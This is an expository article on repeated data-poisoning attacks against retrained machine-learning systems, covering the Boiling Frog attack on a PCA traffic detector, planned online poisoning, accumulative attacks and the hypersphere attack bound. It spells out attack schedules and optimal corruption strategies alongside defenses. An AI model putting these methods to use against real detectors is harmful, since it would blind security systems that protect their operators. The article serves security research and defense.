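# Repeated attacks on training data and the role of expert-vetted initial data

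## Attacks on training data as a game between attacker and learner

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning system learns from. Security systems are especially exposed to it because spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detectors learn from traffic that comes partly from the people they should keep out. A spammer, for example, writes some of the mail that a spam filter trains on. Theoretical work on the problem goes back to at least 1993, but much of the current vocabulary comes from a group of computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. Starting in 2006, they classified the possible attacks and then described them as a game between an attacker and a learner.

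Two types of learner appear throughout this literature. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, usually "harmful" and "benign". An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever lies too far from them. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study one of the simplest versions. Their detector averages its training points and flags any new point that lies further than a fixed radius from that average. Because it needs no examples of attacks, it can catch new ones. Both types of learner can produce false positives, which are benign inputs flagged as harmful, and false negatives, which are harmful inputs let through.

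In computer security, the data a system receives in use usually follows a different distribution from its training data, although most learning methods assume the two are the same. Network traffic changes with the time of day, as Kloft and Laskov point out, and the requests that programs make to an operating system depend on which applications are running. This drift in normal data is the main reason operators retrain their detectors, in the extreme case after every new data point. A second reason, given by Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is that a detector that keeps changing is harder for an attacker to study and adapt to.

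A system that retrained on everything it saw would train on the attacker's data too. One precaution is self-filtered retraining, in which the system adds a new point to its training set only if the current model classifies it as normal. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, describe such a classifier as one that "bootstraps itself", and they use this method in their model of a detector with a spherical normal region to keep arbitrary data out. However, the filter is only as good as the current model, and every point it admits changes that model slightly.

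### Kinds of attack

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classify attacks by three independent properties. The first is influence. A causative attack changes what the model learns by influencing its training data, while an exploratory attack looks for mistakes the trained model already makes. The second is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, while an availability attack gets so many benign inputs rejected that the system becomes useless. The 2006 paper defined availability attacks more broadly, counting errors of both kinds. The third is specificity. An attacker may target one particular input or accept any error from a broad class.

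Their example of a causative integrity attack is a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur, not their order, treats the two messages as identical. If the filter retrains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the sales pitch through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and a word that strongly indicates spam, such as "Viagra", is harder to make look legitimate. An exploratory attacker with the same aim would leave the training data alone and disguise the pitch itself, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms.

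An attacker can also use training data to make the filter block legitimate mail, by sending spam stuffed with ordinary words so that the filter comes to associate those words with spam. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, reports that such an attack made SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter, unusable when the attacker controlled just 1% of the training messages. Huang and colleagues explain that a spammer can benefit from this because a user who keeps losing real messages will probably switch the filter off and then see the advertisements. A dishonest trader might also want the filter to block a competitor's orders.

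### The one-shot game

The 2010 paper turns the causative attack into a formal game. The players are the defender, who runs the learning system, and the attacker. In slightly simplified notation, it goes like this:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, meaning a rule that turns any dataset into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures: A, which shapes the training data, and B, which shapes the data that the classifier will meet in use.
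3. Procedure A fixes a distribution, and the training set X comes from that distribution.
4. Training produces the classifier f = H(X).
5. Procedure B takes into account whatever the attacker can find out about X and f, and fixes a second distribution. The test set E comes from this one.
6. The players add up the cost: the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) in E, where x is an input, y its true label and f(x) the label that the classifier gives it.

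The cost function C represents the attacker's aims. It assigns a high cost to false negatives in an integrity attack and to false positives in an availability attack. In a targeted attack, only a few inputs have a high cost, which is why C depends on x as well as on the two labels. Barreno and colleagues assume for convenience that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses, though they note that their arguments do not depend on this. The exploratory game is the same except that the attacker has no procedure A and so cannot control the training distribution.

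The defender commits first, and the attacker may choose both of its procedures, A and B, with full knowledge of H. B can also depend on the finished classifier, but A cannot, because it corrupts the data before the classifier exists. The attacker can work out in advance what effect the corruption should have, but cannot observe the actual effect and adjust the corruption.

An attacker can succeed with a single attempt. In 1993, Kearns and Li studied a learner that should, with high probability, misjudge no more than a fraction ε of new inputs. As Barreno and colleagues recount, they proved that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent the learner from reaching that goal. In the worst case, the tolerable share of corrupted data is therefore slightly smaller than the acceptable error rate, at just under 4.8% for a target error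 of 5%.

Theorists still work on the single round. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies an attacker with a fixed poisoning budget who knows the test input in advance and corrupts part of the training set to make the learner fail on that input; it cites the Berkeley paper of 2006 for the model. (The phrase "security games" also names a separate literature on scheduling patrols, which Kinsey (2024) treats apart from adversarial learning and which plays no part here.)

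### The iterated game

Barreno and colleagues need only a few lines to define the repeated version. The game runs several times, each player tries to minimise the total cost accumulated over all the runs, and both players have all the information from earlier rounds. Over T rounds, with fₜ for the classifier of round t and Eₜ for its test set, the defender's total is

Σ (t = 1 to T) Σ ((x, y) in Eₜ) C(x, fₜ(x), y).

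Repeating the game changes what a good attack is. A corruption that causes no test errors is wasted in the one-shot game, but in an early round of the iterated game it can help the attacker by making a later error easier to produce. The attacker also knows the round 1 classifier before choosing the corruption for round 2, which is feedback that the one-shot game does not provide.

The defender can also study past rounds and change the learning procedure. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) develops a version in which the defender instead combines several predictors so that the total loss stays close to that of the best one in hindsight.

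The definition does not specify how data carry over from one round to the next, but this retraining rule determines whether an attacker can build on earlier attacks. If the learner started afresh each round, using data unrelated to its earlier behaviour, the attacker could still use what it had learned, but its earlier poisoning would have no lasting effect. A learner that keeps its old data also keeps any poison in them. Under self-filtered retraining, earlier rounds also affect later ones because each round's model selects the training data for the next.

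Huang and colleagues observe that past models can influence future ones even when old data is discarded, since the last model usually selects or labels some of the new data. Sometimes this influence passes through a person. A SpamBayes user who finds an attack message among the normal mail may well mark it as spam and retrain the filter on it, which is what the sender of an availability attack hopes for. The user is less likely to notice legitimate mail in the spam folder, so the resulting damage can go uncorrected. Huang and colleagues called retraining "perhaps the most desirable but also least well-understood aspect" of learning against an adversary.

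### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can change

Security analysts normally assume that the attacker knows a lot. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that cryptographers have long followed. It holds that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because a system that depends on a secret fails as soon as the secret gets out. For a learning system, Huang and colleagues distinguish between knowledge of the algorithm, the features (the measurements that represent each input) and the data. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. Anyone can read the source code of SpamBayes, for instance. Features are often standard for a given task or easy to approximate.

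Training data are easier to protect, so assumptions about what the attacker knows of them vary more. Kloft and Laskov make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the trained model exactly at every stage of the attack. They reason that someone who can eavesdrop on the application the detector protects will collect roughly the same innocuous data that the detector trains on, and can build a close copy of the model.

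Nelson warns that analysing an attacker without limits reveals little about how a system fares against realistic ones, and may make machine learning look hopeless for security when it isn't. He therefore analyses several levels of attacker knowledge, including the worst case. A defence that holds against an all-knowing attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same powers and aim. An attack that needs complete knowledge shows the limit of what is possible, but is much weaker evidence of what a real intruder would manage.

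Attackers also differ in how they can change the data. In what Huang and colleagues call the insertion model, the attacker adds a limited number of points but may give them any content. This suits spam, where the sender writes whatever they like and effort is naturally measured by the number of messages. In the alteration model, the attacker may change any or all of the points, but only to a limited degree, and effort is measured by the total size of the changes. This suits a detector that records the volume of traffic in each stretch of time. An attacker cannot add a stretch of time to the records, but can send extra traffic during one to raise its reading. Other people's traffic counts towards the same reading, so the attacker cannot set it at will.

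The "alteration" in the traffic example means that the attacker distorts the measurement while it is happening, and never edits the record afterwards. Kloft and Laskov describe the general case in terms of file permissions, with an attacker who can "append" to the training data but cannot "write" over what is already there. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that attackers on classifiers, too, usually cannot reach an existing training database but can often supply new material, for example through the honeypots (decoy machines) and web repositories that collect malware for training. Careful labelling by hand limits attackers further, since they can then choose an example's content but not its label.

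The initial data therefore matter a great deal. Work on repeated attacks commonly assumes vetted initial data, meaning a first training set that is mostly or wholly benign because human experts have checked it. Kloft and Laskov, for example, start their detector from "purely innocuous data", and Nelson starts his from N benign points. In practice, according to *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), anomaly detectors are trained on data assumed to be clean, but this assumption is not always verified because checking large datasets is expensive.

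Suppose the experts have vetted the first training set correctly and it is clean. If the system trains only once, on that set alone, a causative attacker who can only add data cannot influence it. In the iterated game, the same set protects the first round, but from the second round on the system learns from whatever data arrives, including any the attacker adds. How much does a clean first set protect the system in those later rounds?

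## How small corruptions build up over successive retrainings

Poisoned data from the first round of training affects the fifth only if something carries its effect forward, and the same is true of the benefit of a clean initial training set. Four things can carry either effect forward: old data that stay in the training set, new data that the previous model selected or labelled, users' corrections, and the model's weights.

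### What one round passes on to the next

When a learner never discards data, each new attack point makes up a smaller share of the total than the one before. Huang and colleagues therefore think that keeping everything favours the learner. They report that, for a detector with a spherical normal region, the number of points the attacker must control grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move the sphere. However, the detector also adapts more and more slowly to ordinary changes in the data.

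Operators who cannot accept that drawback train only on recent data. Old poisoned data then drops out of the training set, but its effect can persist if each model filters the data used to train the next one.

Users who correct a spam filter overlook some kinds of error more than others. Huang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect users to mark spam as legitimate, but users might well mark an ordinary message as spam if it has been scrambled and given a few spam-like elements. An attacker who relies on honest users' labels can therefore build up false positives more easily than false negatives. On web mail services, however, some account holders may be attackers who mislabel messages on purpose.

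The last channel is the model's weights. Many systems never retrain from scratch. They take the last model and adjust it to the newest data, a practice known as continual learning. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe a broad family of these methods with one update rule. In round t the learner chooses the weights w that minimise

(average loss on the data of round t) + ½ ‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²,

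where wₜ₋₁ stands for the weights of the previous model. The second term penalises movement away from that model, and the defender can make movement in some directions more expensive than in others. The learner no longer has the earlier datasets, but whatever they did to the model is still in wₜ₋₁. Deleting a poisoned batch after the update therefore does not undo the damage.

### The "Boiling Frog" attack

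Nelson works through an attack that uses only the second of these channels, selection by the previous model. The attack targets a detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004 to spot unusual surges of traffic in a backbone network, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack. The test network was Abilene, an American research backbone with 12 nodes. Traffic can enter and leave at any node, so there are 144 possible flows. The operator sees only the total volume on each of 54 links, not the individual flows. These links are the two directions of the 15 connections between nodes, plus an entry and an exit link for each node. Each measurement covers five minutes, so a week yields 2,016 measurements.

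A flow adds to the reading of every link on its route, so the readings rise and fall together, and a few patterns account for most of their variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns. It looks for the direction in the 54-dimensional space of readings along which the data vary most, then for the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In Abilene, four directions captured most of the variance. The detector treats the space they span as normal and measures how much of a new reading x lies outside it. It raises an alarm when

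‖P(x − c)‖² > Q,

where c is the average reading in the training data, P projects onto the 50 remaining directions, and Q is a threshold set from the training data.

The attacker wants to send a flood along one particular flow without triggering an alarm. PCA picks directions by variance, so the attacker makes the traffic on that flow vary more during training. If the variation is large enough, the normal space turns towards the target flow, and a flood along it leaves only a small remainder outside. Nelson assumes that the attacker can add traffic ("chaff") but cannot delay or remove anyone else's. The most practical scheme is to add chaff when the link is already busy, which stretches the peaks and leaves the troughs alone. At time t the attacker adds

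a(t) = (max{0, x(t) − α})^θ,

where x(t) is the current volume on the link where the attacker injects chaff, α is usually the average volume, and θ sets the intensity. The attacker needs to see only that one link.

Nelson first tested poisoning within a single training week, using real Abilene traffic from August 2004. He chose the two consecutive weeks on which the detector worked best, poisoned one flow at a time in the first week, and simulated a flood in every five-minute window of the second. Without poisoning, 3.67% of the floods escaped detection. With chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, 28% escaped. With the same increase, 38% escaped when the simulated attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. At 20% added traffic, the detector's performance was close to random guessing.

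An operator might notice a 10% jump. The Boiling Frog attack, which takes its name from the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly enough, spreads the increase over many weeks. The detector retrains weekly, using only the traffic of the week just past, and the operator first removes every time window that the current detector has flagged. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The detector trains on a week of clean traffic.
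2. During the next week the attacker adds a small total amount of chaff, A₁.
3. The clean detector flags some of the poisoned windows, and the operator deletes them. The rest go into the new training set.
4. The new detector's normal space leans slightly towards the target flow. Chaff along that flow now leaves a smaller remainder outside the normal space than it did the week before.
5. The attacker multiplies the dose by a constant κ, so that Aₜ = κAₜ₋₁, and the cycle repeats until the week of the flood.

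The weekly clean-up fails because it compares new traffic with a standard that the previous week's poisoned data has already shifted. The clean first week of data leaves the training set at the first retraining, and after that it affects training only through the traffic that the first detector let in.

Nelson explains that the attacker increases the chaff gradually to keep it low relative to the previous week's traffic, so that the detector rejects little of it. A constant amount would soon stop working, because each training set contains only one week of data and would look much like the last. A fixed percentage increase keeps shifting the detector, while each increase stays in the same proportion to the data the detector has already trained on.

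With κ = 1.15, the share of floods that escaped detection rose from 3.67% to more than 70% after three weeks of poisoning. At 1.05 it reached 50% in the same time, and at 1.02 it passed 50% within ten weeks. At 1.01 the rise took longer still. Under the three slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week, and the rest entered the training data. The detector rejected much more chaff under the 1.15 schedule at first, but after a month it had shifted so far that the rejection rate fell to the same low level.

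These results come from simulated traffic, with daily and weekly cycles fitted to the Abilene data and no long-term drift. Nelson could not run the multi-week attack on the real traffic because Abilene changed so much over six months that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack. He argues that steady traffic is the ideal case for PCA, so a detector that fails there will probably fail in practice too. That is plausible, but because the traffic was simulated, the weekly percentages illustrate how the attack works rather than predict how well it would work on any real network.

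By Nelson's comparison, a one-week attack needs an immediate traffic increase of roughly 18% to reach 50% evasion, while a gradual attack reaches it in three weeks at 5% a week. If the 5% compounds, the increase is almost 16% by the third week. The gradual attacker then sends nearly as much extra traffic in the final week as the one-week attacker does, and mainly avoids the sudden jump.

### Antidote, a detector less sensitive to outliers

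PCA is easy to steer because variance squares each deviation, so a few extreme readings have a lot of influence. Nelson's alternative, Antidote, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data points from their median. An attacker must control half the data to push this quantity arbitrarily far. Antidote uses an existing algorithm, PCA-Grid, to search for the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest. It also replaces the average reading with a type of median and uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

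On clean traffic, Antidote did almost as well as the original detector. Under one-week poisoning, about half as many floods evaded detection as with PCA at any given level of chaff. The difference was larger over many weeks. At growth rates of 1.01 and 1.02, Antidote consistently rejected about 9% of the chaff, and the evasion rate was still below 20% after ten weeks. At 1.05 and 1.15, the evasion rate peaked after a few weeks and then declined, because Antidote rejected a growing share of the chaff as the amount increased.

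The detector can catch the attack if the corruption increases too quickly. Slow schedules still made progress over successive retrainings, although Nelson's curves seem to level off eventually. The comparison between PCA and Antidote also calls for some caution, because Nelson designed the chaff with PCA in mind. The all-knowing attack was the most effective one against PCA but the least effective against Antidote, which probably reflects the design of the attack as much as the strength of the defence. Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on Antidote would be.

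### Planning an attack on a data stream

The Boiling Frog schedule is a rule of thumb. An attacker with a model of the learner could instead calculate the best sequence of corruptions. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, set this up as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for making a series of decisions when each one affects the situation in which the next takes place. Their learner updates after every data point, which makes each point a round of its own. The model has these parts:

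- The state at time t is the pair (θₜ, zₜ): the learner's current parameters and the clean data point that has just arrived.
- The action is the point aₜ that the attacker passes on to the learner in place of zₜ.
- The transition consists of the learner's update, θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ), and the arrival of a new random data point.
- The cost at time t is λ·g(θₜ) + d(zₜ, aₜ). Here g measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, d measures how much the attacker altered the point, and λ sets the balance between them.

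The attacker minimises the expected sum of these costs over time, with later costs discounted by a factor γ per step. A greedy attacker minimises only the cost of the current step. A single data point usually moves the model very little, so the immediate benefit of a large alteration rarely outweighs its cost. The benefit comes from later steps, which start from a model more favourable to the attacker, and a greedy attacker ignores them.

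The attacker cannot know which data will arrive, so Zhang and colleagues use a method called model predictive control. At each step the attacker draws a plausible future from the data seen so far, works out the best series of alterations for that future, carries out only the first one, and then plans again. They also tried an attacker that learned a fixed policy in advance by reinforcement learning.

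The simplest experiment drew data from two overlapping clusters on a line, centred at −1 and +1. The learner initially estimated the centres at −2 and +2 and adjusted its estimates slightly with each point. The attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3, further from the true centres. Over 500 steps, the attacker's loss was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with the greedy attack, barely an improvement. The two planning attacks reduced it to 1,265 and 1,267. An attacker who knew the entire data stream in advance had a loss of 1,256, so not knowing the future data made almost no difference to the planning attacks.

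The planners made large alterations early, drove the estimates quickly towards the target, and then needed only small alterations to hold them there. Tests on ten standard datasets, with 300 steps each, showed the same pattern. In several of them, the planners' accumulated cost climbed above the greedy attacker's during roughly the first 50 steps and fell well below it afterwards. When limited computing time forced the planner to look only 20 steps ahead instead of 80, its behaviour fell between that of the full planner and that of the greedy attacker, which looks one step ahead.

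Starting with large alterations is the reverse of the Boiling Frog schedule, which starts small. The two results are compatible because the attackers face different obstacles. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, nobody inspects the data, so a large alteration carries a larger penalty for the attacker but always goes through. Nelson's operator deletes whatever the current detector flags, so most of a large early dose is lost. In both cases, a patient attacker accepts a worse result now for a better one later, but the defender's filter determines whether that means starting with large or small alterations.

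The attacker's goal also affects which points it changes. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) compares two attackers who know the whole data stream and can change a limited number of points in it. One cares only about the final model, while the other wants every model along the way to do badly. The first mostly changed points near the end of the stream and the second mostly changed points near the beginning, although on some image data one of the attack methods spread its changes more evenly.

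The learner's step size could override this. When each new point counted for much less than the one before, both attackers concentrated on the start of the stream, since the early points largely fixed the result. These learners were also the most vulnerable. Every learner in these experiments began from a classifier trained separately on clean examples, as many as the 400 points in the stream, yet the attacks still worked well on three of the four datasets. So even with vetted initial data, a learner that takes large early steps gives whoever supplies the first new data much influence over the result.

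*Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) analyses a linear regression model under attack and finds that a simple greedy strategy can come close to the optimum. How much an attacker gains from planning ahead therefore depends on the learner, and the greedy attacker's poor results in the two-cluster experiment do not generalise to all models. The paper also finds a critical attack strength beyond which accuracy drops sharply.

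### Quiet preparation for one damaging update

If an attack lowers a model's accuracy a little with every batch, an operator who watches accuracy has time to notice the fall and stop training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that does no visible harm for many updates and then ruins the model in a single update.

It relies on a simple approximation. Suppose the learner takes one gradient step of size β on a batch of data S. Its loss on a separate validation set V then changes by about

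−β · ∇L(V) · ∇L(S),

where ∇L(V) and ∇L(S) are the gradients of the loss on the two sets and the dot between them is the inner product. In normal training the gradients point in roughly the same direction. The product is positive, and the loss falls. During what Pang and colleagues call the accumulative phase, the attacker steers the model towards parameters where the product is strongly negative for one particular batch, the trigger. At the same time the attacker keeps validation loss within a set tolerance, so that accuracy looks normal. When the trigger arrives, an ordinary training step makes the model much worse. The trigger batch itself can be perfectly clean.

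Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained an image classifier on clean data for 20,000 updates. A single poisoned batch then reduced its accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. In another run, they followed the clean training with 1,000 subtle poisoned updates, which left accuracy at 82.09%. One update on a clean batch then reduced it to 27.66%.

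That figure comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute model updates from their own data and send them to a central server. The attacker in the simulation tampers with the updates themselves. Attackers who can only alter training images have much less power. The largest drops they caused were around 12 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for a poisoned trigger batch alone. When they could alter only a tenth of each batch, the drop was at most about six points. The attacker also needs to know the model's parameters at every step, which is realistic for a participant in federated learning but less so for an outsider who uploads pictures.

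More clean training at the start did not help. Pang and colleagues repeated the federated experiment with 100 passes through the clean data instead of 40. With one of the limits they placed on update size, accuracy after the trigger was 25.45%, compared with 38.37% after the shorter clean phase. In this experiment, the clean data affects later training only through the weights, and the attacker needed only 1,000 updates to make them vulnerable.

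The attack also shows why the share of poisoned data can mislead when training never stops. In the example with 40 clean passes, the attacker altered all the data in the next two passes, but this was only 4.8% of all the data used to train the model. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) similarly argues that most existing defences fit continual learning poorly because they assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad. The attacker in that paper can access the data of only one task in the sequence and never sees the model. A defence that looks for a poisoned minority within the current batch is unlikely to work if the attacker controls most of that batch.

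### What repetition gives the defender

Repeated retraining gives the defender a record of which data arrived, how much of it the model rejected, and how far each update moved the model. A defender who trains only once has no earlier data or model to compare with. Under the faster Boiling Frog schedules, for example, Antidote rejected increasing amounts of traffic, and an operator who saw rejections rise every week would have reason to investigate.

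Hu and Duan look for poisoning in the changes from one model to the next. A single unusually large change is ambiguous, because it may mean that the latest data are poisoned or that clean data are correcting a corrupted model. Their test therefore combines the last two changes so that the influence of all earlier rounds cancels out, leaving a score that depends only on the two most recent datasets. If this score exceeds a set multiple of its recent average, the system discards both updates and returns to the model before them, because the score does not show which dataset was bad.

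The experiments used two image collections, each divided into 100 successive tasks, with ten tasks poisoned at random. The test caught every attack in both. In the experiment that built on a pretrained model, accuracy stayed stable and did not reveal the attacks, but the detection score showed clear peaks. With the poisoned tasks removed, the model performed about as well as an unattacked one.

Their theory also shows the limits of such evidence. For a linear model with K poisoned tasks out of T, they prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to K²/T. A fixed number of attacks therefore matters less as clean rounds accumulate, but twice as many attacks require four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. If the attacker poisons a constant fraction of all tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction, no method in the family they study can guarantee that the model converges.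 The defender cannot distinguish a steady malicious shift from a genuine change in the world, so any setting that blocks one also blocks the other. Every such method can therefore fail in some cases, but an attack of this kind does not always succeed.

Slow attacks are probably a weak point in practice too. The poisoned tasks in these experiments were isolated and produced visible peaks. An attacker who increased the dose gradually might raise the recent average along with the score, much as the Boiling Frog attack shifts the standard for the next week's clean-up. Hu and Duan did not test this. Detection can also come too late. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studies drift in a running simulated robot rather than poisoned training data, but the timing problem is similar. At moderate drift, the robot's control failed within about 30 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data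 to raise an alarm.

The defender's other advantage is that it can change the learner between rounds. Hu and Duan apply this to an attacker who poisons many tasks, but only with limited noise that has no consistent direction. Discarding suspicious tasks is useless here, because the defender would discard nearly all of them. Instead, the defender recalculates in every round how strongly to limit changes to the model in each direction, assuming the attacker will focus on the directions where the model is most sensitive. The model then converges faster under attack than with a standard rule that ignores the attacker.

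The right change to the training method depends on the attack. Hu and Duan also tested iCaRL, a method that stores some earlier examples and mixes them into each new training round. When only ten tasks were poisoned, the stored clean examples limited how far the attack shifted the model, and iCaRL did better than a method that only penalised movement of the weights. When attacks were frequent and used well-aimed noise, iCaRL did considerably worse.

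Wang and Chaudhuri suggest a simpler change, using the average of the models from the second half of training so far instead of the latest one, so that no small group of data points has much influence, but they did not test it. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) later examined four standard defences and found that each can either resist or permit rapid poisoning, depending on the conditions. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the original learning problem was.

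Defenses have done better in recent tests against cruder attacks. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested several continuously updating learners for networks of connected devices against flipped labels and added noise. Under the heaviest poisoning, the best learners with adversarial training (practice on deliberately corrupted examples) still reached F1 scores of 0.904 and 0.933. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one measure, on which 1 is perfect. Neither label flipping nor added noise involves the planning across rounds that made the attacks of Zhang and Pang so effective.

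Going back to an earlier model works only if the defender still has one from before the attack. Hu and Duan's system stores only the three most recent models to save memory, so if it misses a corruption at first, every stored model will contain it a few rounds later.

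## How a large vetted start slows an attacker when no data are discarded

A vetted first training set has its most lasting influence on a detector that never discards it. Blaine Nelson analysed this case in his 2005 master's thesis and in a 2006 paper with Anthony Joseph, and calculated the smallest number of points an attacker needs to succeed. That number grows exponentially with the distance the attacker has to move the detector, and it is proportional to the size of the first training set.

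The model grew out of a virus detector that Nelson and four colleagues at Berkeley had built to find machines infected with mass-mailing viruses by monitoring outgoing email. In tests on six viruses, it classified about 99% of messages correctly. According to Nelson, the team had never considered that someone might contaminate the detector's training data. To study that danger, he replaced the detector's first stage, a one-class support vector machine (a method that learns a boundary around normal data), with a simple sphere, which is easier to analyse. He hoped to extend the results to the original method but had not done so by 2010.

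Spheres are also used in practice. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, point out that spheres are simple to train and that a kernel function can extend them. The kernel function implicitly maps the data into a space with more dimensions, where a sphere can correspond to a much more irregular region of the original data.

### The rules of the model

- The detector accepts any point within a distance R of the mean of its training data and flags everything else. R never changes.
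- The first training set consists of N benign points.
- The detector goes through T rounds of self-filtered retraining, so it adds only new points that its current sphere accepts.
- It never removes a point from the training set.
- The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular target, which lies δ radii outside the surface of the first sphere. The attacker therefore has to move the centre δ radii towards the target.
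- The attacker supplies all the data after the first set and knows the state of the detector at every step. The attacker's effort is M, the total number of points supplied.

(Nelson writes D where δ stands here. His text defines D as a number of radii, but his formulas divide it by R, as if it were a distance.)

Keeping R fixed is fairly realistic. Kloft and Laskov, who use the same rule, explain that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms. If the radius adjusted itself to the data, the attacker could poison it too.

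### The best attack, step by step

The attacker has to decide where to put the points and how many to send before each retraining.

When a point x joins a training set with mean c, the mean moves by (x − c)/S, where S is the size of the set including x. A point further from the mean moves it more, but the detector ignores any point further away than R. Only movement towards the target helps the attacker, so the best position is on the surface of the detector's current sphere, where the line from its centre to the target crosses it. The sphere stays fixed until the detector is retrained, so all the points sent before then should go to the same spot. Retraining moves the sphere, and the next batch should go to the corresponding spot on the new surface.

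The whole attack takes place along one line, so the number of features the detector measures doesn't affect the result. If the detector uses a kernel, there may be no real input that corresponds to the ideal attack point, but Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker can get close enough with moderate extra effort.

**How far each batch moves the sphere.** Let Sₜ be the size of the training set after retraining t, so that S₀ = N and the final size is N + M. The batch before retraining t contains Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁ points, each one radius from the current centre. It moves the centre by

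(Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁)/Sₜ = 1 − Sₜ₋₁/Sₜ

radii. The movement depends only on the share of the enlarged training set that the new batch makes up. Adding up all T retrainings gives

δ = T − Σ (t = 1 to T) Sₜ₋₁/Sₜ.

The attacker must decide how to divide the points among batches. A big batch moves the sphere further now, but its points stay in the training set and, like the N benign points, make the sphere harder to move later. Barreno and colleagues wrote in their 2006 paper that points placed early "weigh down the hypersphere".

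The best compromise follows from the formula for δ. The attacker wants the sum of the ratios Sₜ₋₁/Sₜ to be as small as possible. Multiplied together, these ratios always give N/(N + M), because every intermediate size cancels out. When positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest if they are all equal. The training set should therefore grow by the same factor at every retraining, and each ratio should be

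(N/(N + M))^(1/T).

**The price.** Putting this ratio into the formula for δ gives the greatest movement that M points can buy:

δ = T [1 − (N/(N + M))^(1/T)].

Solving for M gives the number of points the attacker needs:

M = N [(1 − δ/T)^(−T) − 1] ≥ N (e^δ − 1).

The expression on the right is the limit as T grows, so more retrainings reduce the number of points the attacker needs, but never below this limit. The formula allows fractions of a point, so a real attacker, who has to send whole points, may need slightly more.

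The batches also grow by a constant factor, like the weekly doses in the Boiling Frog attack, but here they grow because the data set they have to move keeps getting larger.

### The comparison with stacked blocks

Nelson derived the equal-ratio rule by turning the attack into a problem about balance. A builder stacks T blocks, each of length 2R, at the edge of a precipice, and chooses the weight of each block so that the top one reaches out as far as possible without the stack falling. A weight N sits on the outermost tip of the top block.

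To get the greatest reach, the builder places the outer edge of each block directly under the centre of mass of everything above it. Each block is 2R long, so its centre of mass is R further in. Adding the block therefore pulls the combined centre of mass inwards by R times the block's share of the total weight so far. The sphere's movement follows the same formula. The weight on the tip corresponds to the vetted data, the top block to the first batch of attack points, the next block to the second, and so on down to the precipice. The reach of the stack equals the distance the sphere moves.

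The comparison shows why the vetted data matter. With no weight on the tip, the first block can stick out by half its length, however light it is. If the tip carries a heavy weight, the first block can barely stick out unless it is also heavy, and every block beneath it must then be heavier still.

Identical blocks with nothing on the tip give a well-known puzzle, in which the reach grows as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, in units of R. The sum has no upper limit but grows extremely slowly. Kloft and Laskov's proof of the exponential bound uses the same series. They let the detector retrain after every single point, so there are no batches to divide up. With N points at the start, i attack points move the sphere by

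1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/N)

radii. Turning this round gives i ≥ N(e^δ − 1), the same floor as Nelson's. In this version, as Kloft and Laskov note, the attacker does not need to plan ahead, since the point that moves the sphere most at each step also gives the best result over the whole sequence.

### What repetition gives the attacker

If the detector retrains only once, the formula becomes δ = M/(N + M), which is always less than 1. The sphere can never move a full radius, however many points the attacker sends, because every point in the new training set lies inside the first sphere and so their mean must too. Any target at least one radius outside the first sphere is therefore safe. With N = 1,000, an attacker can move the sphere half a radius with 1,000 points and nine-tenths of a radius with 9,000.

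A second retraining changes this because the detector tests new points against the sphere that the first batch moved, so it can accept points that the original sphere would have rejected. Each retraining moves the centre by less than one radius, so T retrainings move it by less than T radii. The total distance has no limit if the number of retrainings is unlimited.

For a given number of points, however, patience helps the attacker only up to a limit. The following table gives the number of attack points needed when N = 1,000.

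| Retrainings | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 3,000 | impossible | impossible |
| 4 | 2,160 | 15,000 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 1,868 | 8,313 | 34,401 |
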